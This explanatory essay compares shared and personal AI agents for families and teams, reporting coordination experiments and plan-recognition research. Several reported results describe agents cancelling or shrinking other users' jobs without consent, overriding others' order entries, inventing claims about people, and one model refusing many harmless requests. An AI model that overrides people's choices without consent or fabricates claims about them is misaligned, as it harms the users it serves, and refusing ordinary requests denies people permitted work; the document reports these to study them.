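In one of the computing scenarios, four researchers want 288 million tokens from a budget of 100 million. Nadia needs 40 test runs as evidence for a launch decision on Monday. Rosa has a large job that she says can wait until Friday, so any sensible plan puts Nadia's runs first. But all the jobs start automatically. If no agent stops any of them, they compete for the budget, and much of it can go to work that never finishes.

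Every agent could cancel any job, but a smaller share of agents did anything in larger teams. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents and 82% of GPT-5.6-sol agents acted at least once, compared with 10% and 25% in teams of sixteen. In a regression over all the runs, the lower scores of larger teams were associated with low participation, late starts and especially spending on unfinished jobs. This is consistent with no agent taking responsibility for deciding what to leave out, but a regression can't establish this.

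Some agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 agents did it 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with these takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them, because the agents were at least making choices. The total score doesn't measure the effect on the people whose jobs were stopped. Opus 5 also spread its results across users more evenly than Sonnet 5 and the GPT models, according to the Jain index, a common measure of evenness.

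As a remedy, Paliskara and Namchittai tried adding a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In one version only the lead could change jobs, and in the other it gave advice. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. With added instructions for the lead to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight did better than the shared agent.

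That last result is weaker evidence for personal agents than it looks. Every lead had instructions to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the shared agent had instructions only to do its best for everyone. A shared agent with the lead's instructions might have done just as well, but the experiment didn't include one.

The release queue separates the effect of a lead from the effect of knowing the priorities. In its hardest scenario, four fixes need 130 minutes of testing and only 105 minutes remain. Messaging teams reached 65% of the best plan with Opus 5 and 55% with Sonnet 5, and the shared agent reached 79% with either model. The researchers then tried several changes to the messaging teams:

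| Change to the messaging team | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65% | 55% |
| A lead with no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| A written charter asking agents to agree on an order by value, with no lead | 81% | 58% |
| All agents know the release manager's priority order, with no lead | 97% | 67% |
| The same, and the owner of the last fix stands down at once | 83% | 95% |
| A lead, the priority order, and a first message from the lead that drops the last fix | 95% | 96% |

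A lead who didn't know the priorities made things worse. An agreed order helped both models. It was enough for Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 also needed an explicit decision about who would miss out. The figures for the last three changes come from only four or five runs each, so the smaller differences could be chance. The shared agent didn't know the release manager's order either, but it worked out most of the order from the requests. Across all three scenarios, 97% to 100% of the pairs of fixes it merged were in order of value, compared with 19% to 49% for the messaging teams.

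This suggests that a rule such as "medical appointments come before errands" would help the family's three agents more than putting Ben's agent in charge of the car.

### When agents have the facts but don't act on them

Dennis, who is 77 and takes the blood thinner warfarin, phones the clinic at 8:00 to move next week's routine blood test. At 9:16 his daughter Karen phones about her inhaler. She mentions that an emergency dentist has put her father on metronidazole, an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen the effect of warfarin. He needs a blood test the same day under the clinic's advice. Neither call is urgent without the other, and if each patient has a separate agent, the calls go to different agents.

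This is the same problem as the family's Saturday. To isolate it, the experiment ran each clinic scenario in two versions, one where the patient gives all the facts in a single call and one where the facts arrive over two to five calls. When one call contained everything, messaging teams came within four points of the shared agent for Sonnet 5 and both GPT models. When the facts were spread over several calls, the teams trailed the shared agent for all five models, by 8 to 36 points. The gap was widest for GPT-5.6-sol, where the team scored 57% and the shared agent scored 93%.

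Scattered facts were only part of the problem. Among the patients with scattered facts whom Opus 5 teams failed to book in time, some agent had every relevant fact by the end of the run in 80% of cases, and in 57% the agent handling the patient had them all when it last acted. That agent often booked the patient for a later day when it should have moved a routine appointment. Sonnet 5 teams lacked information more often. One agent had all the facts at some point for only 47% of their missed patients. In 78% of the misses with scattered facts, Sonnet 5 offered something else, such as a place on the waiting list or self-care advice.

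Only GPT-5.6-terra teams did better with messaging. Teams of every other model did as well or better without it, and Opus 5 teams scored 81% without messaging and 70% with it. Agents could still share facts without messages because they could all read notes on a patient's record and see the calendar. GPT-5.6-terra's result may be partly due to the test software, which switched an agent off after five empty replies in a row. This happened in 118 of the model's 120 runs without messaging.

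What did help was telling the agents exactly what to do. The best set of instructions had three parts:

1. Don't send an urgent patient away with anything less than an appointment today.
2. Act on news about a patient even if it comes from someone else, and look up that patient's record.
3. Finish the booking before ending the call.

Success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams, compared with 84.3% for the shared agent, and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams, compared with 74.2%. Opus 5 did almost equally well with two other sets of instructions, so the first instruction, which all three sets shared, probably produced most of the improvement. Sonnet 5 gained another nine percentage points when its instructions included the second.

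The result shows that much of the clinic gap came from how the agents behaved, and that a few sentences of instructions could change that behavior. It doesn't show that personal agents are better when both kinds have the same instructions, because the shared agent again worked without the new ones. The size of the original gap also calls for some caution, because Paliskara and Namchittai screened the clinic scenarios during development so that a shared Sonnet 5 agent could succeed in 80% of cases. This may have left out cases that are hard for a shared agent.

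### When an agent commits before reading its messages

Four colleagues are sharing a dinner order with a $92 limit. Darius has celiac disease, and the certified gluten-free dishes are expensive. He left a note asking his agent not to spend the shared budget on them, because two plain gluten-free side dishes will do. An order that respects his note costs $91.90. If another agent orders him the gluten-free burger to be kind, someone else may not get enough food.

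In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that confirmed it either belonged to the person who made the specific request or had been sent that request. But the request was in the agent's context (the text it can take into account) when it confirmed in only 47% to 67% of these runs. This is because a message reaches an agent only when the agent's current turn ends, so an agent that is filling the cart can go straight on to checkout while the message waits.

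Teams honored the request in 56% to 68% of runs when it was in context and in 19% to 36% when it wasn't. Even the higher range is below the shared agent's rates of 75% with Sonnet 5 and 88% with Opus 5, so reading the request late is probably only part of the problem.

The agents also changed each other's entries. Depending on the model, 65% to 77% of team runs included an override, meaning an edit that broke the request and left the person worse off. One Sonnet 5 run had 519 of them. Agents also invented claims about people, as Ben's agent would if it told the others that Ana dislikes fish without having read anything to support that. Invented claims appeared in 58% of Opus 5 runs and 53% of Sonnet 5 runs. Opus 5 itself made these judgments, and the researchers didn't check them against human ratings.

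Overrides and invented claims both occurred often in teams that did badly, but Paliskara and Namchittai don't blame the gap on either one, because the analysis doesn't establish that they caused the failures. Agents undid many of the overrides in time. In 45% of the Opus 5 runs with an override, the request was back in place at checkout.

There is better evidence about committing too early, because the researchers changed that behavior directly. They took team runs that had failed and repeated them with different safeguards. Since the outcomes vary by chance, they also repeated the same runs with no change at all:

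| Safeguard | Failed Opus 5 runs that now honored the request | Failed Sonnet 5 runs that now honored the request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead can check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| The agent can't check out while it has unread messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| The same, plus notes on each person's items and a sign-off from each person's agent | 78.9% | 72.0% |

Allowing only a lead to check out did not help, presumably because a lead with unread messages can commit just as early as anyone else. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed far more of the failures. The extra notes and sign-offs may have helped a little more, but the margins of error overlap.

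Written rules helped only partly. In a separate set of runs, the agents' instructions told them not to check out until everyone had something in the order, and not to change another person's items until that person's agent agreed. The share of runs that honored the request rose from 44% to 58% for Opus 5 and from 37% to 61% for Sonnet 5, still well short of the shared agent. More than 90% of the harmful edits to other people's items still came before any message from the owner's agent. When a group's agents share a cart, calendar or booking, it therefore seems wise to enforce rules like these in the software as well as state them in the agents' instructions.

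Which remedy works depends on the setting. A lead with clear priorities helped with the computing budget, but a lead who only controlled the checkout didn't help with the group order. Messaging also uses many tokens. In one pass through MAMUBench, Opus 5 teams that messaged each other used about 3.4 billion tokens, out of 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together.

### When identical agents all choose the same thing

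Agents can also fail a group by being too similar. The October 2026 experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server B could finish two jobs per round. Server A had recovered from a breakdown and had room for six, but the official status report still listed it as unavailable.

In the key test, nine agents had one round left, and they all received a record showing that a job had just succeeded on A. If *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, the number of finished jobs was

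*min(m, 6) + min(b, 2)*

so seven agents on A and two on B would finish eight jobs. Four of the five models sent every agent, or nearly every one, to A and finished about six. B stood idle. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, leaned the other way and finished 4.88 on average.

Each agent's choice was understandable, since A was working and had more room. But nine agents with the same instructions and information, and no way to see one another's choices, will each pick A with the same probability. At best, each would choose A about 74% of the time, and together they would finish 7.4 jobs on average. Telling two of the models that nine agents were competing didn't stop the crowding.

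Giving agents different random numbers helped some models finish more jobs. The researchers added a number to each agent's instructions without saying what it was for. When all nine agents in a group had different numbers, GPT-6.1 Sol finished 7.25 jobs, compared with 6.00 without numbers. When all nine had the same number, it finished only 5.12, because whole groups switched to B together. Gemini also reached 7.25 with different numbers. Claude Haiku 5.5 ignored the numbers and sent everyone to A, and GPT-6 Luna's results barely changed. In an earlier test with random numbers, Claude Opus 5.5 refused a third of the requests.

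This applies only partly to agents that work for different people. The agents in the experiment had identical instructions and histories, couldn't exchange messages, and pursued only their own jobs. Ana's agent and Ben's agent would know different things about their users, and those differences might lead them to make different choices, as the random numbers did. But Haiku's results show that they might not, because a difference only helps if it affects the choice. In Paliskara and Namchittai's experiments, where each agent had its own user and instructions, the reported failures were of other kinds, such as inactivity and early commitment.

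The risk is greatest when many people's agents receive the same news at once and have no personal reason to prefer one option. Suppose Chloe's handball club emails nine families that one parent has six spare seats and another has two. If every family's agent immediately asks for a seat in the bigger car, three players are turned down while two seats in the other car stay empty. That does little harm if there is time to ask again. When the researchers allowed a second round, or reduced the number of jobs to six, no work was lost to crowding. Three agents in one household can also tell each other what they are about to do.

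### The case for personal agents

A group may have good reasons to accept a somewhat worse plan. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, make the fullest argument for agents that are loyal to one person. They distinguish a representative, who acts for one party as a lawyer does, from a go-between, who moves among several parties as a matchmaker does. They argue that today's big online platforms are go-betweens that serve themselves. If such a company owned a person's agent, it would know that person as well as a close friend does, and could use that knowledge to steer what the person buys, reads and believes.

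They propose "agent advocates" instead, which the user controls and which act only in the user's interest. Their case has several strands:

- **Privacy.** An advocate could run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud, and could block attempts to track the user.
- **Bargaining.** If buyer and seller each have a representative, they can deal with each other directly, and a company in the middle has less scope to tilt the terms.
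- **Freedom to leave.** An advocate can make it easier to move between services, which weakens the hold of any one of them.
- **Dispersed control.** No single company would decide what everyone's agents may do.

No experiment supports these arguments and predictions. Kapoor and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an agent is loyal, and that a company that starts out building advocates may later change course. They also concede that advocates do nothing to solve the problems that arise among many agents, including collective action problems, and these are the problems that "Worse Together" measured.

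Their main contrast is also between user control and platform control, which is separate from how many people an agent serves. Ana's family could run one shared agent on a computer at home that loyally represents all three of them in dealings with the garage or an insurance company. Each of them could instead have a personal agent that quietly favors its maker's products. Much of the argument for advocates is therefore about who owns and runs the agent.

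When Ana and Ben disagree, an agent that works for both is a go-between, not a representative of either. That suits them when they are planning a dinner. But if they were separating and had to divide their savings, neither should rely on an agent that also works for the other. Likewise, an employee asking for a raise shouldn't rely on an agent that also advises the manager. A shared agent could also reveal something that one member told it in confidence. If Ben sets it up and holds the password, he may have more say than the others over what it does. A fault or a break-in would also affect the whole family at once.

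### Can an agent stand in for one person?

A loyal agent is of little use if it misjudges what its user would want. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to define and test a good representative. Under its definition, an agent represents someone well if the group's decision is worth as much to the participants, on average, as it would have been with the real person taking part. The paper argues that requiring the agent to say exactly what the person would have said demands too much, because many differences in wording don't affect the decision. That requirement can also demand too little, because small errors may build up over several rounds of discussion.

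They tested this with data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, and an AI mediator drafted a statement that the group might agree on. Each person then criticized the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms and tested them on people and questions that were not in the training data. They replaced either one person's criticism or everyone's with model-written ones, then had the mediator revise the draft.

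The revised statements were clearly worse than the originals for the people being replaced when the models were untrained, but about as good or only slightly worse when the models were trained. Larger models did better. In one example, a participant supported some form of wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people away. The small trained model wrote only that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the issue well. The larger one also agreed, but it included the worry about rich people leaving.

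The evidence covers only part of this idea. People still wrote their own opinions, and the agents supplied only the second step. The study used a model to estimate how much each person would agree with the result instead of asking them. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulating discussions and don't recommend using them to replace people in real decisions.

Judging a representative by the outcome also doesn't reveal whether the procedure gave the person a fair hearing, which would matter in a family. The mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. If a group ignores Chloe's objections anyway, an agent that never raises them will produce the same outcome as Chloe herself and count as a good representative. The test can show only that an agent did no harm under the existing procedure.

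### Evidence from work and from markets

The company Every, which publishes a newsletter and sells AI tools, has moved from personal agents to shared ones. It had given each employee an agent, but concluded in 2026 that this had been "the wrong starting point". Some of the trouble came from unstable software, and some came from giving each person a separate agent. Employees had to fix their own agents, and many wanted the help without the upkeep. When one person adds a skill to a shared data analysis agent, the whole team benefits, whereas ten personal agents would each need the same update. A personal agent's knowledge also goes to waste when its owner leaves the company.

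Every was preparing to sell the shared version when it published this account, which gives no measurements. The company also hadn't decided how much access different people should have through a shared agent, a question that rarely comes up when each agent has one owner.

Personal agents may also bargain less well once everybody has one. Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* describes a simulated market in which customers' agents write to service providers. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and the net benefit to participants dropped by 88%. Adding prices to the market recovered most of the loss. One household can't cause this alone, but it can avoid adding to it. If the family needs a garage, one agent can ask for quotes for all three.

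### Choosing an arrangement

A group can combine the two arrangements. The family could keep three personal agents and add a shared planner that learns only what a joint plan requires. Chloe's agent would tell the planner that she has to be across town by 11:00 on Saturday, without sharing the rest of her conversations. The planner would propose a plan, and each personal agent would check the plan against what it knows about its user. The experiment by Jarrett and colleagues has a similar structure, with one mediator and a representative for each person, and so do the computing teams with a lead.

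This design keeps some of the privacy and loyalty of personal agents, but it is only as good as the facts those agents pass on. It also needs the safeguards that helped the messaging teams, such as known priorities and a block on commitments while messages are unread. None of these studies tested it with a real family, so the table's entries for mixed designs are the least certain.

| Condition | Arrangement it favors | Reason |
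| --- | --- | --- |
| Members share an aim and must divide something scarce | Shared agent | It can compare all the requests and decide what to leave out |
| Each member knows only part of what the plan depends on | Shared agent | It has the facts together, as with Dennis's two phone calls |
| The group is large and has no agreed priorities | Shared agent | Fewer personal agents act as the team grows |
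| Nobody wants to maintain an agent of their own | Shared agent | One person's upkeep benefits everyone |
| Requests don't affect one another | Personal agents | There is nothing to coordinate, and each member keeps their privacy |
| Members are bargaining with each other or have opposed interests | Personal agents | An agent that works for both sides can't fully represent either |
| Members don't trust whoever runs the shared agent | Personal agents | No one person or company controls them all |
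| Members have personal agents already, and the priorities are clear | Mixed: personal agents with a lead or a written order of priority | With these additions, some teams matched or beat the shared agent |
| Several agents can change the same order, booking or calendar | Mixed: personal agents with checks built into the software | Blocking checkout until agents had read their messages recovered many failed runs |
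| Most matters are private but a few need a joint plan | Mixed: personal agents that send selected facts to a shared planner | The planner can look for a joint plan without seeing everything |

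## Recognizing that several requests belong to one plan

Under any of these arrangements, an agent has to notice which requests go together. Chloe's match and Ana's shopping look unrelated until someone notices that the two places are five minutes apart. Conversely, two people may ask about the same evening for unrelated reasons. The agent has to judge from a few short messages whether there is a common plan, who is in it and what it is for.

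### What makes a plan joint

People can do the same things at the same time with or without a joint plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses John Searle's example of people scattered around a park who run to a shelter because it starts to rain. In a second version, the same people make the same movements as dancers in an outdoor performance. An observer couldn't tell the two apart from the movements alone, and Searle concludes that the difference lies in what the people intend. Matching times and places in a calendar are therefore evidence of a joint plan, but they don't prove that one exists.

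The philosopher Michael Bratman has worked out what the people would have to intend. His 1992 account of "shared cooperative activity" has three marks, as Grosz and Kraus (1996), in *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, summarize it: members respond to one another, are committed to the activity, and are committed to supporting each other in it. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, builds a shared intention out of ordinary individual ones. For two people traveling to Boston, it has five parts:

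1. Each intends that the two of them travel there together.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention. Throwing the other person into the trunk of the car doesn't count.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other on the way.
4. Each will keep the intention if the other does and drop it if the other does, other things being equal.
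5. All of this is largely in the open, so each can know it about the other.

Bratman offers these conditions as sufficient, and allows that people may act together in other ways. Much of what the members intend can go unstated, and they can have different reasons. Ana may be hosting a dinner to see her mother, while Ben is doing it because he likes to cook. So an agent doesn't need to find a common motive or an explicit statement of the plan. It should look for details that clash, such as a meal timed for 6:00 when Ben is fetching the guest at 7:00. If one person pulls out, it should check whether the others still want to go ahead.

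*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) focuses on what happens when one member of a group learns something the others don't know. Driver A is leading driver B home, and each intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A realizes that he doesn't know the way, he has no reason to go on leading, and nothing in the agreement stops him from speeding off. The plan can fail even if both drivers are considerate, because B may think A has given up when A makes an unexpected turn. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) contrasts such a convoy with ordinary traffic, where drivers coordinate without acting as a team.

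Their remedy is a joint persistent goal. It relies on mutual belief, which means that each person believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. Two people have a joint persistent goal *p* if they meet two conditions:

- They mutually believe that *p* isn't yet true and that both want it.
- Until they mutually believe that *p* is achieved, impossible or no longer called for, they mutually believe that each has *p* as a "weak goal". A person with a weak goal either still wants *p*, or has privately found out that it is achieved or impossible and wants the other to know.

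A member who finds out that the goal is hopeless can therefore stop working toward it, but takes on a new commitment to tell the others. Tambe (1997), in *Towards Flexible Teamwork*, built this idea into a working program called STEAM, in which team members send each other messages to meet such commitments.

The theory suggests that a household agent should watch for a member who has dropped out of a plan without telling anyone. If Ben cancels the roast while Ana is still timing the potatoes, the agent should make sure Ana finds out. It probably shouldn't try to hold Ben to the plan. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argues that leaving a joint activity requires everyone's agreement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people will find this too strong.

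Grosz and Kraus look more closely at how members divide the work. They wrote their theory of SharedPlans as a specification for designing cooperative computer agents, and don't present it as a complete account of how people behave. A group with a complete SharedPlan has these components:

- The members mutually believe in one recipe, meaning a set of steps that would achieve the aim.
- Each member intends that the whole thing get done and that the others succeed in their steps.
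- Each step has a person or subgroup with a plan for carrying it out.

In their example, Kate makes an appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make the dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know how Dan makes lasagna, but they can't both use the same pan at once. She also intends for him to be able to make his dish, so she is committed to staying out of his way and may help him.

When a plan is unfinished and nobody has taken on a step, Grosz and Kraus require only that the members believe someone can do it and that each is considering whether to commit to seeing it done. Steps are easily missed at this stage, as when Ana and Ben each assume that the other has ordered the cake. An agent that keeps a list of the steps can look for any that have nobody assigned.

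Under these theories, Ben, Chloe and Ana had no joint plan for the car on that first Thursday evening. Each intended something of their own, and nobody had a view about how the three of them should use the car. So an agent has to recognize the plans people already have, and also notice when requests would fit into a plan nobody has made, then propose one. The proposed plan becomes joint only if the members accept it, which can take just a few words. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives "Want to X?" and "Sure" as an exchange that creates a joint commitment.

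### Inferring a plan from what people do and write

Researchers call the search for existing plans plan recognition. When several people are involved, it goes like this:

1. List the possible groupings. Three requests allow five: all separate, three ways of pairing two of them, and all together.
2. List the goals that each group might have.
3. For each combination of grouping and goals, estimate how likely the observed messages and actions would be if it were true.
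4. Weight that figure by how plausible the combination was beforehand, and rank the results.

In symbols, the probability of a hypothesis *h* after observations *O* is

*P(h | O) ∝ P(h) · P(O | h)*

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With four candidate goals for every group, three requests already give 116 hypotheses. Ten requests allow 115,975 groupings before anyone considers goals.

*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) shows most of these steps in a very simple simulated world, where four agents stacked blocks in two hidden teams of two. Six possible assignments to teams and 1,092 possible goals for each team gave about 7.15 million hypotheses at every step. A trained model estimated how probable each move would be under each combination of team and goal.

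The score of a whole hypothesis was the sum of its teams' scores, so the program could calculate the best total each grouping might reach and skip those that couldn't make the top ten. At the last step it built 10 complete hypotheses instead of 7.15 million, and its top ten matched those from an exhaustive search.

The program ended with the right teams and goals in all 20 runs. It identified the teams after 1.6 steps on average but needed 6.4 to 7.2 steps to identify the goals as well, in runs that lasted only 7.0 to 8.4 steps. This suggests an agent may learn who is working together well before it learns what they are doing. But each team had its own blocks, so touching a block revealed the team. The shortcut also works only if one team's score doesn't depend on another team's goal. In a family with one car, Ben's choice of a time may well depend on what Ana wants to do.

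The difficulty of the search depends heavily on the number of people. Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle (2010), in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, treat it as a jigsaw puzzle. The observations form a grid with a column for each agent and a row for each time step, and a library contains known team plans as smaller grids. A solution covers every observed action exactly once with pieces from the library. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, like the general team problem, and remains so even if every plan in the library is for a team of three.

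*The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer, 2015) gives a more encouraging result for households. If the number of agents is fixed, computing time grows at a manageable (polynomial) rate with the size of the plan library and the observations.

The puzzle is an imperfect model of family life. People switch between activities, and Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2011) proved in *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* that this makes the problem NP-complete even when only one person is acting. One action can also belong to two plans, whereas jigsaw pieces can't overlap. Ana's drive across town, for example, serves both the match and the dinner. And nobody has a complete library of a family's plans. With only a handful of requests, an AI agent can still check every grouping, so the hard part is estimating how probable each one is.

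In *Too many cooks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied agents that must infer one another's intentions while cooperating. In a simulated kitchen inspired by the video game Overcooked, two or three cooks prepare a dish without communicating. Using a method called Bayesian Delegation, each cook keeps a probability for every way of assigning cooks to tasks, including assignments where two cooks share a task. When a cook makes a move that helps finish a task, assignments that give the cook that task become more probable. Assignments start with a higher probability if their tasks can be finished quickly, and tasks that can't begin yet are excluded.

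The researchers compared the method with four simpler ones in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. The table shows the average number of time steps, with a limit of 100:

| How the cooks choose their tasks | Two cooks | Three cooks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 |
| Same starting probabilities, never updated | 37.6 | 41.3 |
| Equal starting probabilities, updated after each move | 50.4 | 56.8 |
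| Updated, but two cooks never share a task | 71.6 | 67.2 |
| Each takes the quickest task and ignores the others | 71.1 | 75.9 |

With two cooks, most of the benefit came from a good starting guess, and updating that guess mattered more with three. Knowing what the family usually does on Saturdays may help a household agent as much as reading any one message closely.

Wang and colleagues also showed six scenes to 45 people and asked what each cook was doing. The people's answers matched Bayesian Delegation better than any of the alternatives. In one scene, a cook carried a tomato to the counter, either to put it on a plate or to free its hands to chop lettuce, and a few more moves made clear which. Similarly, an agent in doubt can sometimes wait for another message. But all the cooks were working on the same dish, so the experiment didn't test whether observers could tell that there was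 a common plan.

Messages between members can reveal more than their movements do. In *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) tracked a team through its members' messages. They call it a powerful aid to assume that members' activities are consistent with one another. But an agent can't rely on that assumption to find someone who has quietly dropped out, because that person's activities are no longer consistent with the others'.

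In *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings*, Kim, Chacha and Shah (2013) tried to recover a whole plan from a conversation. They asked 23 pairs of people to use text chat to plan a rescue after a fictional radioactive leak. Each pair had two robots, two medical crews and a mechanic to send around a building, and a robot had to inspect each room before any person went in. More than a trillion plans were possible.

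Their program treats each message as partial, unreliable evidence of the final plan. It starts by assuming that the pair probably chose a plan that works, and it uses a standard planning tool to check whether a candidate plan breaks any rules. It then makes small random changes to a candidate, such as moving an action earlier, and tends to keep changes that make the plan fit the messages better.

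The program's accuracy averaged 83% across three measures. Of the actions in its inferred plans, 92% were in the pairs' real plans, and it put any two correct actions in the right order 86% of the time. It rejected only 71% of the ideas that people had mentioned and then dropped. Without the planning tool, average accuracy fell to 77%, mostly because the program got the order wrong more often.

The program didn't use the order of the messages or any record of whether a message proposed, accepted or rejected something, which may be why it kept so many abandoned ideas. An agent that read "let's have fish" but ignored "no, Mum hates fish" would likewise keep fish in the plan. People also converted every message into a structured form by hand, which a current language model could probably do. Each pair knew that it was making a plan, so the program never had to decide whether there was one.

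The clinic experiment by Paliskara and Namchittai, which used current language models, comes closer to that decision. To help Dennis, an agent had to connect his call with one from his daughter, Karen. Scattering the facts over several calls hurt the shared Sonnet 5 agent badly but not the shared Opus 5 agent, so at least one strong model can act on facts that arrive separately. But Karen named her father and his medicine, a more obvious link than most families' messages contain. The experiment also scored whether patients got their appointments, so it doesn't show how often agents connect unrelated people.

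### Deciding whether to join requests or ask

Suppose Ana asks for a curry recipe for seven people on Saturday, and Ben asks the agent to order a dessert for seven for the same day. Before looking at these details, the agent puts the probability that two such requests belong together at 0.2. If they do, the probability of both mentioning Saturday and seven people is 0.6, and if they don't, it is 0.05. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they belong together is now

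*(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.16 = 0.75*

If the agent treats the requests as one plan, it will choose a dessert that goes with curry and have it delivered to the house. It gains 10 points if the dessert is for Ana's dinner, but loses 15 if it is for a party at Ben's office. The agent loses 1 point if it asks Ben.

| What the agent does | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Joins the requests now | 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 15 = 3.75 |
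| Asks Ben, and joins them only if he says yes | 0.75 × 10 − 1 = 6.5 |
| Keeps them separate | 0 |

The agent should ask. With these values, asking is the best choice whenever the probability is between 10% and about 93%, as long as Ben answers in time. But if he could easily change the delivery address, so that a mistake would lose only 3 points, joining the requests immediately would be worth 6.75 points, and the agent should do that and tell him. Questions about what people would like to eat can wait until the agent knows the dinner is shared.

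The evidence was strong because it was 12 times as likely with a common plan as without one. Saturday alone would have been much weaker evidence, since families do many things on Saturdays. If Ben added that the dessert should suit spicy food, and this was five times as likely with a common plan, the probability would rise to about 94%, just enough for the agent to act without asking. The agent can multiply such ratios only if the clues are independent of each other both when there is a common plan and when there isn't, so a calendar entry and its automatic reminder count as one clue.

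| Signal | Stronger evidence if | Misleading if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same date or time | The time is unusual | Everyone happens to be free then |
| Same place | Few people would go there separately | It is somewhere busy, such as the town center |
| Same budget | The money is for one purpose | The family pays for everything from one account |
| "We" or "us" | The message names the people | Ben means his colleagues |
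| A proposal and a "sure" | People have begun to act on it | They have since dropped the idea |
| One request offers what another needs | Both members would welcome the arrangement | One of them wants to go alone |

An agent needs to interpret the word "we" with particular care because, as Bratman points out, an intention about what "we" will do includes the speaker's own view of who belongs to the group. When Ana says "we" about Saturday, she may be including Chloe, while Chloe may use "we" to mean her handball team.

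### Missing a plan and inventing one

When an agent misses a plan, the group loses a chance to coordinate, and its members may never notice because each answer looks fine by itself. They are more likely to notice when the agent invents a plan. Suppose Chloe asks about the bus to the town center for 3:00 on Saturday, and her mother, Ana, asks about parking there at the same time. The agent tells them both that Chloe can ride with Ana. But Chloe wanted to go by herself to meet a friend, and now she has to explain that to Ana. Even if she doesn't mind, she hasn't agreed to let the agent plan her afternoon.

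People will probably complain more about invented plans than about missed ones, so a developer who relied on complaints could make the agent too reluctant to connect requests. The agent can also mistake its own invented plan for evidence. If it writes "Ana and Chloe, town" in the family calendar, it may later read the entry as a sign that they go to town together.

Sometimes the plan is real, but the agent has assigned the wrong requests to it. The dinner for seven may be happening, but the lemon tart Chloe is asking about may be for a school bake sale. The agent should therefore ask whether each doubtful request belongs to the plan, since asking "Are you having a dinner on Saturday?" wouldn't reveal the mistake.

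When a plan is a surprise, connecting the related requests defeats its purpose. Suppose Ben and Chloe are planning to give Ana an espresso machine for her birthday, and Ana asks the agent to find her a good price on the same model. If the agent tells her that Ben has already ordered one, the family avoids buying a second machine but loses the surprise. Ben and Chloe can discuss the plan with each other, but Ana isn't part of it. Before the agent mentions a plan to anyone, it needs to know who is in it and whether they are keeping it from someone.

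Even a question can give away a surprise. If there is a 40% chance that Ben's request is part of a surprise worth 20 points, then with the values from the curry example, asking Ana loses 1 + 0.4 × 20 = 9 points on average, more than the 7.5 points it could gain. The agent can instead ask Ben whether the machine is a present, without mentioning Ana's search. If he says yes, the agent still has to answer Ana without lying to her or spoiling the surprise.

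## Gathering each member's wishes and keeping confidences

Once an agent knows that several people are planning together, it has to find out what each one wants, and some will tell it things they don't want the others to hear. Suppose Ana asks the agent to plan a family weekend away in May, and she would like to be near a lake. The agent doesn't yet know Ben's work shifts, Chloe's handball dates, or what any of them would give up for a nicer place to stay.

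### Whom to ask, and how to word the question

The agent should ask everyone who will take part, since the plan becomes joint only if they accept it. It should also ask anyone else who has a fact the plan depends on, such as Chloe's coach. Finding that person can be hard. *LM Agents for Coordinating Multi-User Information Gathering* (Jhamtani, Andreas and Van Durme, 2025) tests this with a benchmark called PeopleJoin, in which an agent must answer an employee's question by messaging simulated colleagues in organizations of 2 to 20 people. Each colleague has a different document, and the agent has only brief and sometimes inaccurate descriptions of who knows what.

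With GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the three models, the results on 500 questions were as follows:

| Whom the agent asked | Average score out of 100 | Messages per question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People it chose | 54.8 | 9.0 |
| Everyone, once, with the same question | 34.6 | 11.4 |
| Nobody | 19.2 | 4.1 |

Asking everyone the same thing took more messages and worked worse than choosing whom to ask. But the agent didn't choose very well. On average, it reached 89% of the people it needed, and only 61% of the people it contacted were needed. It scored just 38 on questions where the obvious person to ask didn't have the answer but knew who did.

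Jhamtani and colleagues examined 40 imperfect answers. In half of them, the agent had failed to contact everyone it needed. In another quarter, its questions were badly worded or too specific, so the people it asked concluded that they had nothing relevant. For example, if the agent asks Chloe whether she has a league match on May 16, she may truthfully say no and not mention the tournament that weekend. It would do better to ask what she is doing that weekend, and who would know the times if she doesn't.

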